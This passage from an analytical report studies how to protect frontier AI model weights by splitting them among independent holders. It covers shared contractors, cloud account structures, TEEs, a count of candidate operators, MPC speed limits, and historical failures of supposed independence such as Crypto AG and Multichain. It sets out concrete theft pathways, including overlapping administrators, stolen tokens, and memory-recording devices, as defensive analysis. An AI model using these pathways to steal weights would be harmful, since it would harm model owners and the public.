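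Attestation is harder to repair, because the chips sign the reports. Intel's reports use a 256-bit curve, while AMD's and NVIDIA's use a 384-bit curve that the NSA still accepts as a stopgap. If Valsorda is right and the attack becomes practical, an attacker might be able to forge an Intel report without touching an Intel chip. Forged signatures on software updates would be worse, because every holder that trusted the same key would install the attacker's program.

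Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. The holders of their models' shares may take longer, because some protections stay in equipment for its whole working life (Sabin 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*), and a holder may have to replace the hardware to change them.

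## Shared staff, contractors, buildings and cloud accounts

An attacker can get two shares without exploiting a software flaw if one person can log in at both holders. Even competing companies hire the same contractors, rent space in the same buildings and recruit each other's staff. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, lists employees, contractors and administrators among the insiders who could steal a model. It also counts autonomous AI agents as insiders, so a list of everyone who can reach a share has to include any agent with administrator rights.

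### People with access at two holders

Suppose two cloud companies each hold one of two shares. Both may use the same contractor to repair storage faults and the same manufacturer's technicians to replace broken servers. They may also share an identity provider, a company that runs their login systems and could let someone in as any of their administrators. A dishonest person in one of these jobs might be able to copy both shares without help from either holder's employees. A buyer would then need to bribe only one person instead of two, and there would be one fewer person who might report the offer.

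Staff who change jobs create a similar overlap. An administrator could copy the first holder's share in March, then join the second holder in June and copy its share. Refreshing the shares in between defeats this, unless the first holder forgot to close the administrator's account. The administrator could then log back in to the first holder's systems and copy the current share. An owner could require holders to close accounts on the day somebody leaves, and to keep anyone who has handled another holder's share away from their own until the next refresh.

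### One supplier, hundreds of customers

In September 2023 hackers broke into the customer-support system of Okta, a large identity provider. Okta said the hackers reached files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files contained session tokens, short codes that keep a user logged in, and the hackers used these to take over sessions at five customers. One was Cloudflare, which shut the intruders out but did not replace one stolen token and the credentials of three accounts. In November an intruder used them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and source code.

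A breach in August 2025 affected far more companies. Many businesses run Salesloft's sales chatbot, Drift, on their websites and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The chatbot logs in to each Salesforce account with an access token instead of a password. Hackers stole the tokens, and Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

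*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers copied large amounts of data, including support cases, and searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. If a holder's staff had pasted a server key into a support case, the hackers could have stolen it through a chatbot on the holder's sales page.

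The thefts began by 8 August, and Salesloft cancelled the tokens on the 20th. Its notice that day asked customers to reconnect the chatbot but didn't mention the thefts, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google warned the public on the 26th. An owner that refreshed its shares once a month might not have replaced them between the 8th and the 20th, in which case copies taken from two holders a week apart would still have been compatible.

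Okta, another Drift customer, said that hackers had tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved internet addresses.

Hackers can also steal data from many companies without breaking into a supplier. In a related wave of thefts in 2025, they tricked employees into connecting malicious programs to their companies' Salesforce accounts. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* lists Google, Cisco and Workday among the companies affected. Staff at different holders may fall for the same trick if they are trained in the same way.

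None of these attackers is known to have targeted two particular companies together. The Drift hackers seem to have taken whatever they could reach. Somebody looking for a model's shares would probably start with the holders, list each one's suppliers, and attack a supplier that appeared on every list.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. But for nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. To satisfy the rule, it had Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervise the work. The news organisation ProPublica, which revealed the practice in July 2025, found that many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised, and that a staffing company had hired some of the escorts.

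Escorts pasted the engineers' commands into the system with little review. One told ProPublica that they couldn't tell whether the work was malicious, and a former Microsoft engineer said an escort would miss a harmful script. An escort could likewise mistake a command that copied a model share to another machine for a routine backup.

Microsoft said it monitored the sessions closely and had other safeguards, and nobody has publicly shown that an engineer abused the arrangement. The Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* announced an outside audit and a separate investigation. The Pentagon didn't respond when ProPublica asked that December about the status of both. A law signed the same month bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the department's cloud systems.

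Engineers who work for more than one holder are a concern for a model owner, whatever their nationality. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it also used escorts in a separate cloud for other government customers. Two organisations that rent servers from Microsoft could look like independent holders even though the same engineers maintain both sets of servers. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon now requires cloud companies to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers. A model owner could demand such a record for all work on servers that hold shares, and check whether anyone has worked on the servers of more than one holder.

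### Rivals in one building

Many companies keep their servers in buildings run by colocation firms such as Equinix and Digital Realty. The customer brings its own machines and controls their software, while the firm supplies power, cooling and network connections. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* that a colocation firm housing both parties to an MPC computation has physical access to both parties' servers. It could attach a device that records the servers' memory, like the one researchers used against TEEs.

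MPC also gives holders a strong reason to put their servers close together, because the servers must repeatedly exchange messages and wait for replies. Suppose a model needs 1,000 rounds of messages for each token. A round trip between Virginia and Frankfurt takes about 90 milliseconds, so waiting alone would take 90 seconds per token. Liu and colleagues connected two servers directly and measured a delay equivalent to about 2 microseconds per round trip, which would cut the wait to 2 milliseconds. They estimate, optimistically, that a fast local network and software designed for it could make MPC up to 1,000 times faster than over long distances.

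Liu and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies build small, separately staffed data centres on the same city block and join them by fibre, which would give that speed without a shared building. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500. Separate buildings keep the maintenance crews apart, but one government can still reach them all. For holders that can't afford their own buildings, Liu and colleagues propose cages that erase a server's memory or cut its power when someone breaks in, but they leave the design to future work. In the meantime, each holder could post a guard beside its server, though the guards would have to come from different companies.

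Cloud companies and AI developers also rent computing capacity from each other. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*.

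Suppose an owner gave one share to Google and the other to SpaceX. If Google kept its share on the machines rented from SpaceX, SpaceX's technicians might be able to reach both shares. This may never happen, because Google told reporters that it wanted the chips to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, one of its own products (The Next Web). The owner should still prohibit it by contract, because an agreement with Google doesn't establish who can open the server.

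A data center's landlord may also compete with its tenants. Simon Willison notes that Anthropic later booked capacity in Colossus 2, which SpaceX's AI business uses for its own work. Renting out computing power now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). The company therefore has a lot to lose if a tenant catches it stealing, but a technician who takes a bribe has much less to lose.

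Some servers are several contracts away from the company that uses them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI start-ups quietly offering servers they had rented themselves, with brokers arranging the deals. Separate companies may also own the land, operate the data centre and finance it. The owner of a model normally has a contract only with the holder, so it may not know which other companies are involved.

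### Two accounts inside one cloud

An owner could put the shares in two accounts at one cloud provider to avoid dealing with two companies. Liu and colleagues reject such arrangements because a malicious employee of the provider could see both servers' memory. They add that parties who trust one provider this much could let it run the computation without MPC. Two accounts still stop some attackers, and the owner can separate the servers further.

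Each account has its own logins and permissions, so a thief who steals the login for one gets only one share. But companies often group their accounts under a management account, which in Amazon's cloud gets an administrator role by default in every account it creates. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing any particular login. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both accounts' logins is 0.04%. If the management account's login can open both, the chance of getting both shares rises to just over 2%, and splitting the model adds almost no protection against stolen logins. The owner can prevent this by keeping the accounts unconnected and giving them different administrators.

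The owner can also put the accounts in different regions, such as Virginia and Frankfurt, so that no technician can touch both servers on the same shift. The provider can still manage both remotely.

Encryption protects a share on a disk. If the provider keeps the key, some of its staff may be able to decrypt the share, and a court can order the provider to do so. If the owner keeps the key elsewhere, a stolen disk is useless. But the decrypted share still has to be in the server's memory whenever the model runs.

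Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share one physical server. The program that creates them, the hypervisor, stops customers from reading each other's memory but can normally read all of it. Providers can limit their staff's use of this access. Amazon says its Nitro servers give employees no way to log in or read a customer's memory, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The design makes theft by a single employee much harder, but Amazon still writes the software and could change it by choice or under an order.

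The table assumes that the owner rents both accounts and one root administrator controls them. If two unrelated companies each rent one, neither company's administrator can enter the other's account, but the last two columns stay the same.

| Layer | Root administrator | Provider's staff | Provider under legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Can cross | Can cross with enough access | Can cross |
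| Separate regions | Can cross | Can cross remotely | Can cross, unless foreign law prevents it |
| Encryption, provider keeps keys | Can cross | Can cross with permission to use the keys | Can cross |
| Encryption, owner keeps keys | Can cross with access to the keys | Only while the share is in memory | Only while the share is in memory |
| Virtual machines | Can cross | Can cross through the hypervisor, unless locked out | Can cross |
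| TEEs | Can't cross if only approved code gets the share | Need a flaw or physical access | Needs a flaw, physical access or the chip maker's help |

Separate accounts also fail if somebody steals the provider's own keys. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which let them forge tokens for other people's accounts without needing passwords. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that the hackers had broken into email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. The forged tokens only gave access to email, but a similar key for a cloud's administrator accounts could expose every share stored in that cloud.

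Two well-separated accounts therefore stop a thief with one stolen login, malware on one machine, or an employee of the owner who can administer only one account. An owner worried mainly about stolen logins could get much of that protection by requiring two people to approve any access to an ordinary, unsplit model. That would cost far less than running the model under MPC.

### What TEEs add

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) treats a TEE as a way to divide trust between the chip maker and the people who run the rest of the platform. Data stay private if either the chip's guarantees hold or those people are honest. A cloud employee who wanted a share would have to break the chip's protections as well as abuse their own access.

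TEEs can also stop the root administrator from copying a share. The owner keeps the key to an encrypted share in a separate system, which releases the key only to a TEE whose attestation report matches an approved program. An administrator who starts a different program to copy the share doesn't get the key. This works only if the same administrator can't change the list of approved programs.

The owner now has to trust the chip vendor to design the isolation properly and to certify only genuine chips. Anyone who stole the vendor's signing keys could forge attestation reports, and so could a government that ordered the vendor to misuse them.

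A second account may add little to this protection. If both accounts use Intel's TEEs, the provider and Intel could together obtain both shares, just as they could obtain the whole model from a single Intel TEE. Using AMD's chips for one account would bring in a third company. Amazon both designs and hosts its own TEE, Nitro Enclaves, so using it involves no second company. The provider may not need Intel's or AMD's help anyway, because it can attach a memory-recording device to the servers in its own buildings.

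### A checklist for two holders

An assessor checking whether two holders are independent has to ask about specific overlaps. In 2025 Microsoft gave the Pentagon a 125-page security plan that described escorted access but didn't mention engineers in China or escorts from a staffing company. John Sherman, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor", ProPublica reported.

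The owner should also choose and pay the assessor. Under the government's system, Microsoft hired and paid the company that assessed it. A former Microsoft employee said this amounted to paying for the desired outcome, but the assessor firmly denied it.

| Area | What each holder should disclose | Overlap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Parent companies, large investors and main lenders | One party can direct managers at both |
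| Administrators | Every person and AI agent able to copy the share or change the software that handles it | The same name on both lists, or someone who recently moved between the holders |
| Contractors | Support, maintenance, staffing and security firms, including subcontractors | One firm can reach both servers |
| Buildings | Each server's address, owner, landlord and maintenance crew | One crew can open both servers |
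| Identity systems | Login providers, password-reset services and connected applications | One stolen token or signing key opens both |
| Key custody | Who controls the keys for stored shares, backups and software updates | One party can use both sets of keys |
| Legal control | Countries where the holder, its parent and its landlord operate | One government can give orders to both |

The assessor should compare the actual lists of names and permissions, and try some of the logins, because a holder's written policy may not match what its systems allow. The assessor should check key custody especially carefully, because the cryptocurrency services Ronin and Multichain both lost money after one party gained access to enough supposedly separate keys.

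An overlap matters only if it gives somebody a way to reach the shares of the model. When Google signed its lease with SpaceX, it owned about 5% of the company, according to The Decoder. That stake gives Google an interest in SpaceX's success but not control of its servers. The lease is more serious, because it could put SpaceX's technicians next to the servers that hold Google's share of the model. Both companies are also American, so they would fail the test of legal control for a French developer worried about American orders. An American developer might accept that overlap, because it is already subject to such orders.

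When there are more than two holders, the assessor should combine all their lists and count how many holders each person, firm and government can reach. Comparing holders in pairs isn't enough. If any three of five shares can rebuild the model, the assessor needs to know whether a contractor who works at two holders also works at a third.

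## How many independent operators could run a frontier model

A holder has to compute with its share, so it needs many AI chips. Most companies don't have enough, which rules them out before an assessor checks their staff lists or landlords. The owner has to find at least two independent companies among the rest.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million NVIDIA H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

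OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic has since also made deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google, Meta and SpaceX develop models largely on chips they own.

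Smaller cloud companies are also candidates. IDC (2026) names Lambda and Nebius, along with CoreWeave, as companies Anthropic passed over when it chose SpaceX for a large block of capacity. Converge Digest lists Fluidstack among Anthropic's hosts. That makes ten candidates: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Fluidstack. The list is generous, since the smallest may not have enough spare chips.

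Three of the ten, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, already run complete copies of Claude, which Anthropic sells through their clouds. Splitting the weights between Amazon and Google would not protect them while both companies still ran complete copies. Ending those arrangements would be expensive for Anthropic, which got about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud marketplaces, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

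### From ten candidates to one

Suppose Anthropic is the owner and wants holders with no stake in it, no rival models and no close ties to each other.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX all build their own models. The first three have also invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, and Microsoft bought shares in a private sale at the same time. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

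NVIDIA has invested in CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which also depend on it for most of their chips. In 2025 it agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers, under an order worth $6.3 billion. These ties would give NVIDIA ways to put pressure on all three companies if they were holders.

Fluidstack runs chips in data centres that other companies own, and Google has guaranteed billions of dollars of its rent.

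| Struck out | Reason | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 10 |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Invested in Anthropic and build rival models | 7 |
| Meta, SpaceX | Build rival models | 5 |
| CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda | NVIDIA has invested in all three | 2 |
| Fluidstack | Uses other companies' buildings, with Google guaranteeing rent | 1 |

Only Oracle is left, but a split model needs at least two holders. Oracle is also an awkward choice because it is one of the main hosts of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. OpenAI would get the same list from the same test, since the same five companies compete with it.

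### A less strict count

The test is stricter than it needs to be. A tie between two companies matters mainly if both hold shares, so Anthropic could safely use one of the three clouds that NVIDIA has financed (CoreWeave, Nebius or Lambda). It could also use Fluidstack if Google had no share, though Google might still want the model. With Oracle, that makes three holders. If one dropped out, Anthropic would have no replacement from outside these five companies.

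Investors may also be worth reconsidering. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can direct it, and both would lose money if someone stole the model. Lichtenberg values Amazon's stake at about $161 billion. If stolen copies cut Anthropic's value by 4%, as in the earlier example, Amazon would lose $6.4 billion whether or not anyone discovered the theft, while the rival developer in that example gained only $1.7 billion from the weights. Amazon therefore looks safer than Meta or SpaceX, and adding it would bring the count to four, provided it stopped running complete copies of the model.

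However, Anthropic's contracts weaken its leverage over these two investors. It has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, however much capacity it uses. Unless the contracts make an exception for theft, Anthropic couldn't punish either company by taking that business elsewhere. Anthropic can leave SpaceX, which it pays $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end their agreements with 90 days' notice (filing quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX therefore has only about $3.75 billion of assured income to lose.

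Microsoft is harder to count because, according to Epoch AI, it rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out to its own customers. Its share of the model could therefore end up on another holder's machines, as Google's could end up on SpaceX's.

Three or four independent companies, most of them American, could therefore realistically run a frontier model. An owner that also wanted holders under different governments would have fewer to choose from.

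### Protocols that need more holders than exist

The number of companies that must collude can be smaller than the number of holders. Most MPC protocols for neural networks support at most four parties, according to *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Those for three or four generally tolerate only one corrupt party. A third or fourth holder may make such a system faster or more reliable, but two colluding holders can still defeat it.

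In Shamir's method, multiplying secrets takes more holders than rebuilding them. A two-of-three scheme hides each secret on a straight line and gives each holder one point on it. When the holders multiply their points on two lines, the results lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine. All three holders must therefore take part in the multiplication, although any two could rebuild the weights. In general, a threshold of t needs 2t − 1 holders. If stealing the weights is to require at least three companies to collude, the scheme needs five holders. Requiring four takes seven holders, which is more than the realistic number of operators.

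Additive all-of-n schemes avoid this limit, but most of the protocols designed for neural networks in that setting have only two parties.

Zhang and colleagues make larger groups faster by packing several secrets into one curve, which cuts communication by up to 6.8 times compared with an earlier system. Packing also lets the system withstand fewer colluders. With 11 holders, one secret per curve guarantees that any five learn nothing, but three secrets per curve lowers that guarantee to any three. The largest network they highlight is VGG16, an image-recognition model with about 138 million parameters.

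### What a token costs

The usual starting point for language models is PUMA, a 2023 system that split LLaMA-7B among three servers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *From Models to Services* that PUMA takes about five minutes per token, and that most evaluations stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million parameters.

FuseFSS, built by Ma and colleagues, is much faster. With a graphics card for each of its two parties, it can run LLaMA-7B on 64 tokens of text in 8.9 seconds. One such run, called a pass, produces the next token. The table also includes BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025, which Ma and colleagues tested on their own machines.

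| System | Model and text length | Parties | Hardware | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | LLaMA-7B | 3 | Ordinary processors | Local | About 5 minutes per token |
| BumbleBee | GPT-2, 128 tokens | 2 | Ordinary processors | Test machines | 287 seconds per pass |
| FuseFSS | GPT-2, 128 tokens | 2 and a dealer | One graphics card each | Test machines | 1.1 seconds per pass |
| FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 2 and a dealer | One graphics card each | Test machines | 8.9 seconds per pass |
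| FuseFSS | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 2 and a dealer | One graphics card each | Test machines | 10.6 seconds per pass |

FuseFSS looks about 34 times faster than PUMA, but its times understate how long it would take to run a model with the weights hidden. PUMA hides the weights, while FuseFSS by default hides only the user's text, which takes less work.

The times also leave out the work of the dealer, which prepares fresh random material for every pass. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this took 6.6 seconds and produced 160 gigabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than two minutes, 12 times as long as the pass. When the weights are secret, the dealer and either holder can together recover them, so a two-holder system needs a third independent company unless the owner acts as dealer. BumbleBee needs no dealer, which partly explains why it is so much slower.

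All these models are much smaller than frontier models. If a frontier model has a trillion parameters, it is 125 times the size of LLaMA-3.1-8B and 77 times the size of the largest model in Das and colleagues' review. Nobody has published a test of how the overhead grows over that range. Many large models also reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token. The holders would have to compute with all the weights to hide which ones were in use.

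The extra work MPC requires shrinks the list of possible operators, because every holder has to do it. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) found that MPC made small networks roughly 50 to 200 times slower than ordinary computing, even with only one party and therefore no messages to wait for. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of those served customers, and MPC made a frontier model 50 times slower, each holder would need the equivalent of 30 million H100s to serve the same customers, more than the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide.

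A holder with 500,000 H100s could handle less than 2% of that demand. MPC might therefore suit a small service for a few important customers, but not a product with millions of users. Even the small service would run only as fast as its slowest holder.

### How distance slows the model down

More chips can speed up the arithmetic but can't shorten the wait for messages. Ma and colleagues estimate the total time over a network as the computing time, plus the time to send the data, plus the number of message rounds times the round-trip delay. A round trip across the Atlantic takes roughly 80 milliseconds, so the 1,000 rounds assumed in the earlier example would add about 80 seconds per token.

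Their published times provide an estimate to replace the 1,000. They project that BERT-base, which has 12 layers, would take 3.36 seconds on a local network with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds. Computing accounts for 1.02 seconds and sending data for 1.78. The remaining 0.56 seconds is enough for about 1,115 rounds. The same calculation gives about 2,230 rounds for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, so each layer needs about 93. A frontier model with 100 layers would need about 9,300 rounds if it used similar operations.

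| Layers | Rounds per pass | Wait at 0.5 ms | Wait at 4 ms | Wait at 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,115 | 0.6 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 24 | 2,230 | 1.1 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 100 (assumed) | 9,300 | 4.7 seconds | 37 seconds | 12 minutes |

At 12 minutes per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than eight days. The holders could work on other users' questions while they waited, so distance slows each answer more than it reduces the total number of answers. The delay might be acceptable for a large batch of short questions with no deadline, but not for a conversation or an AI agent that has to take hundreds of steps in sequence.

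### Close enough to be fast

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so every 100 kilometres between two holders adds a millisecond to the round trip. For the 100-layer model to produce one token per second, the holders would have to be within 11 kilometres of each other, even if computing took no time. At ten tokens per second, the limit would be about one kilometre.

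The model runs faster if the holders are in the same city or even the same building, but keeping them far apart makes them less likely to share a landlord, maintenance crew or government.

The need for share holders to be close together also rules out many pairs of otherwise suitable companies. SpaceX's Colossus data centre is in Memphis, and a large site that Oracle runs for OpenAI is about 950 kilometres away in Abilene, Texas. If each held a share, the wait would be at least 88 seconds per token. Two companies whose data centres are too far apart would have to build new ones near each other, somewhere with enough electricity for both.

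Protocols with fewer rounds would let holders operate farther apart at the same speed. SHAFT, another recent system, computes one common step in a language model in a fixed number of rounds, however many values it processes. If designers cut the total number of rounds tenfold, holders could be 110 kilometres apart and still produce one token per second. Even without that reduction, three holders could operate in three countries within 11 kilometres of each other at Basel, where Switzerland, France and Germany meet, although their owners' home governments might still be able to give them orders.

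### Ways to find more holders

A university has no AI product to improve and rarely competes with the model's owner. But it usually has few chips, many visitors and constant turnover of students and staff. It also has much less future business to lose than a large cloud company.

**Governments.** A public supercomputing centre has better security and more chips, but still few by industry standards. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips, around 2% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Choosing such a centre also means that a government gets one share without having to issue an order. That might suit a model's owner if it trusts that government and is more worried about thieves or rival companies.

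Each share is as large as the model, so a small firm wouldn't have the hardware to hold one and run its part of the computation. It could act as the dealer, which needs less hardware, but this would add one more company that could help a holder steal the weights. It could instead keep part of a key that the holders need to unlock their shares when they start their servers. That would protect backups and servers that are switched off, but once the model was running, the holders would have their shares in memory and could pool them without the small firm.

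The model's owner could hold one share of an all-of-n scheme itself, and Anthropic may soon have a place to do so. Forlini reports that around the end of September 2026 Anthropic began signing leases for a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it will rent computing capacity in data centres managed by outside partners. Anthropic would still give up some independence, because those partners could have physical access to its servers.

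Adding holders improves security only if they are independent of the existing ones, and in a threshold scheme it can weaken security. Suppose an owner gives one share each to Oracle, Fluidstack, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, and any three shares can rebuild the model. NVIDIA has financed CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, so it could obtain the weights if it used its influence over those three. If the owner instead gave shares only to Oracle, Fluidstack and CoreWeave and required all three to rebuild the model, NVIDIA's influence over CoreWeave would yield only one share.

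## Past cases of security parties that were not independent

An owner can check only the investors, staff and suppliers that a holder reveals or that someone else can find. Governments, browser makers and cryptocurrency users have all relied on parties they wrongly believed were independent. Six such cases differ widely in how long the secret lasted and what exposed it.

### Crypto AG and its hidden owners

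The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Its customers thought they were buying from a private company in a neutral country. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of the company from 12 June 1970. Miller reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) that the BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA continued alone until it sold the company's assets in 2018.

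The two agencies weakened the machines to read customers' messages. At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The agencies also split the company's profits and spent them on other operations. Almost none of the company's employees knew about the new owners, according to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, so few could have exposed the secret.

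Swiss investigators came close more than once to uncovering German and American control of Crypto AG, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the official account by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American agencies owned it and had ordered the weaknesses in its machines. The army's signals office agreed to examine a suspect machine but did not get one until 1982, and a year later it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. In 1994 the police questioned 20 current and former staff and board members, as well as a salesman whom Iran had imprisoned for nine months. They traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation that held West German money, but closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners.

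Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. It told the police it had no sign of this, because it wanted to read other countries' messages itself and stay on good terms with the Americans. The full story came out only in February 2020, after journalists obtained a leaked CIA history.

A state could buy a small hosting company in the same way and collect the model owner's fees while it looked for a second share of the model. An assessor who asks for a list of shareholders has much less power than the Swiss police had. A state would find it far harder to secretly control a listed company such as Oracle or Amazon, because large shareholders have to declare their stakes. The risk is therefore greatest with the small private companies that the model owner might add when it runs out of large ones.

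### StartCom's undisclosed sale

Certificate authorities are companies that confirm websites' identities, and browsers accept their certificates as proof. StartCom, in Israel, and WoSign, in China, presented themselves as separate authorities. On 1 November 2015 WoSign took full ownership of StartCom through companies in Hong Kong and Britain. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires authorities to report such changes, but neither company reported this one.

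Mozilla traced the chain of companies through public records. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, was a director of every company in it. Wang told Mozilla in February 2016 that StartCom's legal ownership hadn't changed, and in September he still referred to "two independent company". Between those statements, WoSign and StartCom both voted on seven ballots in the industry's standards forum, which allows only one vote per corporate group, though their votes never decided the result.

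Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes more evidence from StartCom's certificates. In December 2015 StartCom closed its website for four days to upgrade its systems. After that, the first digit of its new serial numbers, in base 16, was always between 1 and 6, as it was in WoSign's. StartCom's quiet days for issuing certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

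The investigation began in August 2016, when the software-hosting site GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission (Whalley, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016). Investigators found that WoSign had also backdated certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete algorithm, and that StartCom had done the same after WoSign took it over. Google, Mozilla and Apple stopped trusting new certificates from both companies. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's problems (Mozilla, *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016).

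If the two companies holding a model's shares merged, the model's owner would be in a worse position than the browser makers, even with advance warning. The owner could move one share to a new company and refresh both shares before the deal closed. But if each merging company had kept a backup from before the refresh, the two backups would still add up to the weights. The owner is safe only if at least one of the merging companies has deleted every old copy of its share, and a company can't prove that it has.

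### VPN brands that only looked like competitors

A virtual private network (VPN) app sends a phone's traffic through the provider's servers. This hides the user's browsing from the local internet company but exposes much of it to the provider. Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025), in *Hidden Links*, looked for secret connections between popular Android VPNs. According to TechRadar's *Over 20 VPN apps with 700 million users found to have undisclosed*, they started with the 100 most downloaded apps, narrowed these to 50, and found undisclosed links among 21.

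The VPN apps fell into three families with more than 700 million downloads between them. Arizona State University's *Think your VPN keeps you safe?* explains that members of a family shared code, servers and sometimes encryption keys. The researchers found that anyone who extracted certain passwords from the apps could decrypt customers' traffic. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the apps had been linked, but Open Technology Fund's *Linking Suspicious and Insecure Apps in the VPN Ecosystem* (2025) cites a 2019 count in which 24 companies ran 105 VPNs.

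Some users connect through two VPNs at once so that neither provider knows both who they are and which sites they visit. If one company owns both VPNs, it can link the users to the sites, just as a company that secretly owned two holders of a model's shares could combine those shares.

### One cloud account behind Multichain

Multichain comes closest to a split model because it used MPC. The service let people move cryptocurrency between blockchains by locking their coins on one and issuing equivalent coins on another. Several servers, called nodes, jointly controlled the locked coins. According to a customer that later sued, Multichain's terms promised that the nodes were "incapable of one-person control".

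On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took away Zhaojun, the chief executive of Multichain. His team contacted the node operators and learned that their access keys no longer worked. According to a statement that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance republished, all the node servers were running in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could enter. On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million out of Multichain. Zhaojun's sister found a record of a login from the Chinese city of Kunming, but the team didn't say who was responsible.

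In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court awarded Fantom, a Multichain customer, about $2.2 million. Multichain didn't defend the case, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account and made no finding about who took the money. But the Multichain team's own statement supports the central claim that one person controlled the servers.

An assessor who interviewed the node operators would have met several people with separate access keys, and might have approved the arrangement. The weakness was in the account above theirs, which could lock all of them out. For a split model, the equivalent check is to find out who can reset the administrators' access at each holder, and whether anyone can do so at more than one.

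### Four keys and a forgotten permission at Ronin

The Ronin bridge moved money in and out of an online game, Axie Infinity. Nine servers called validators each had a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, so a community organisation called Axie DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody removed the permission.

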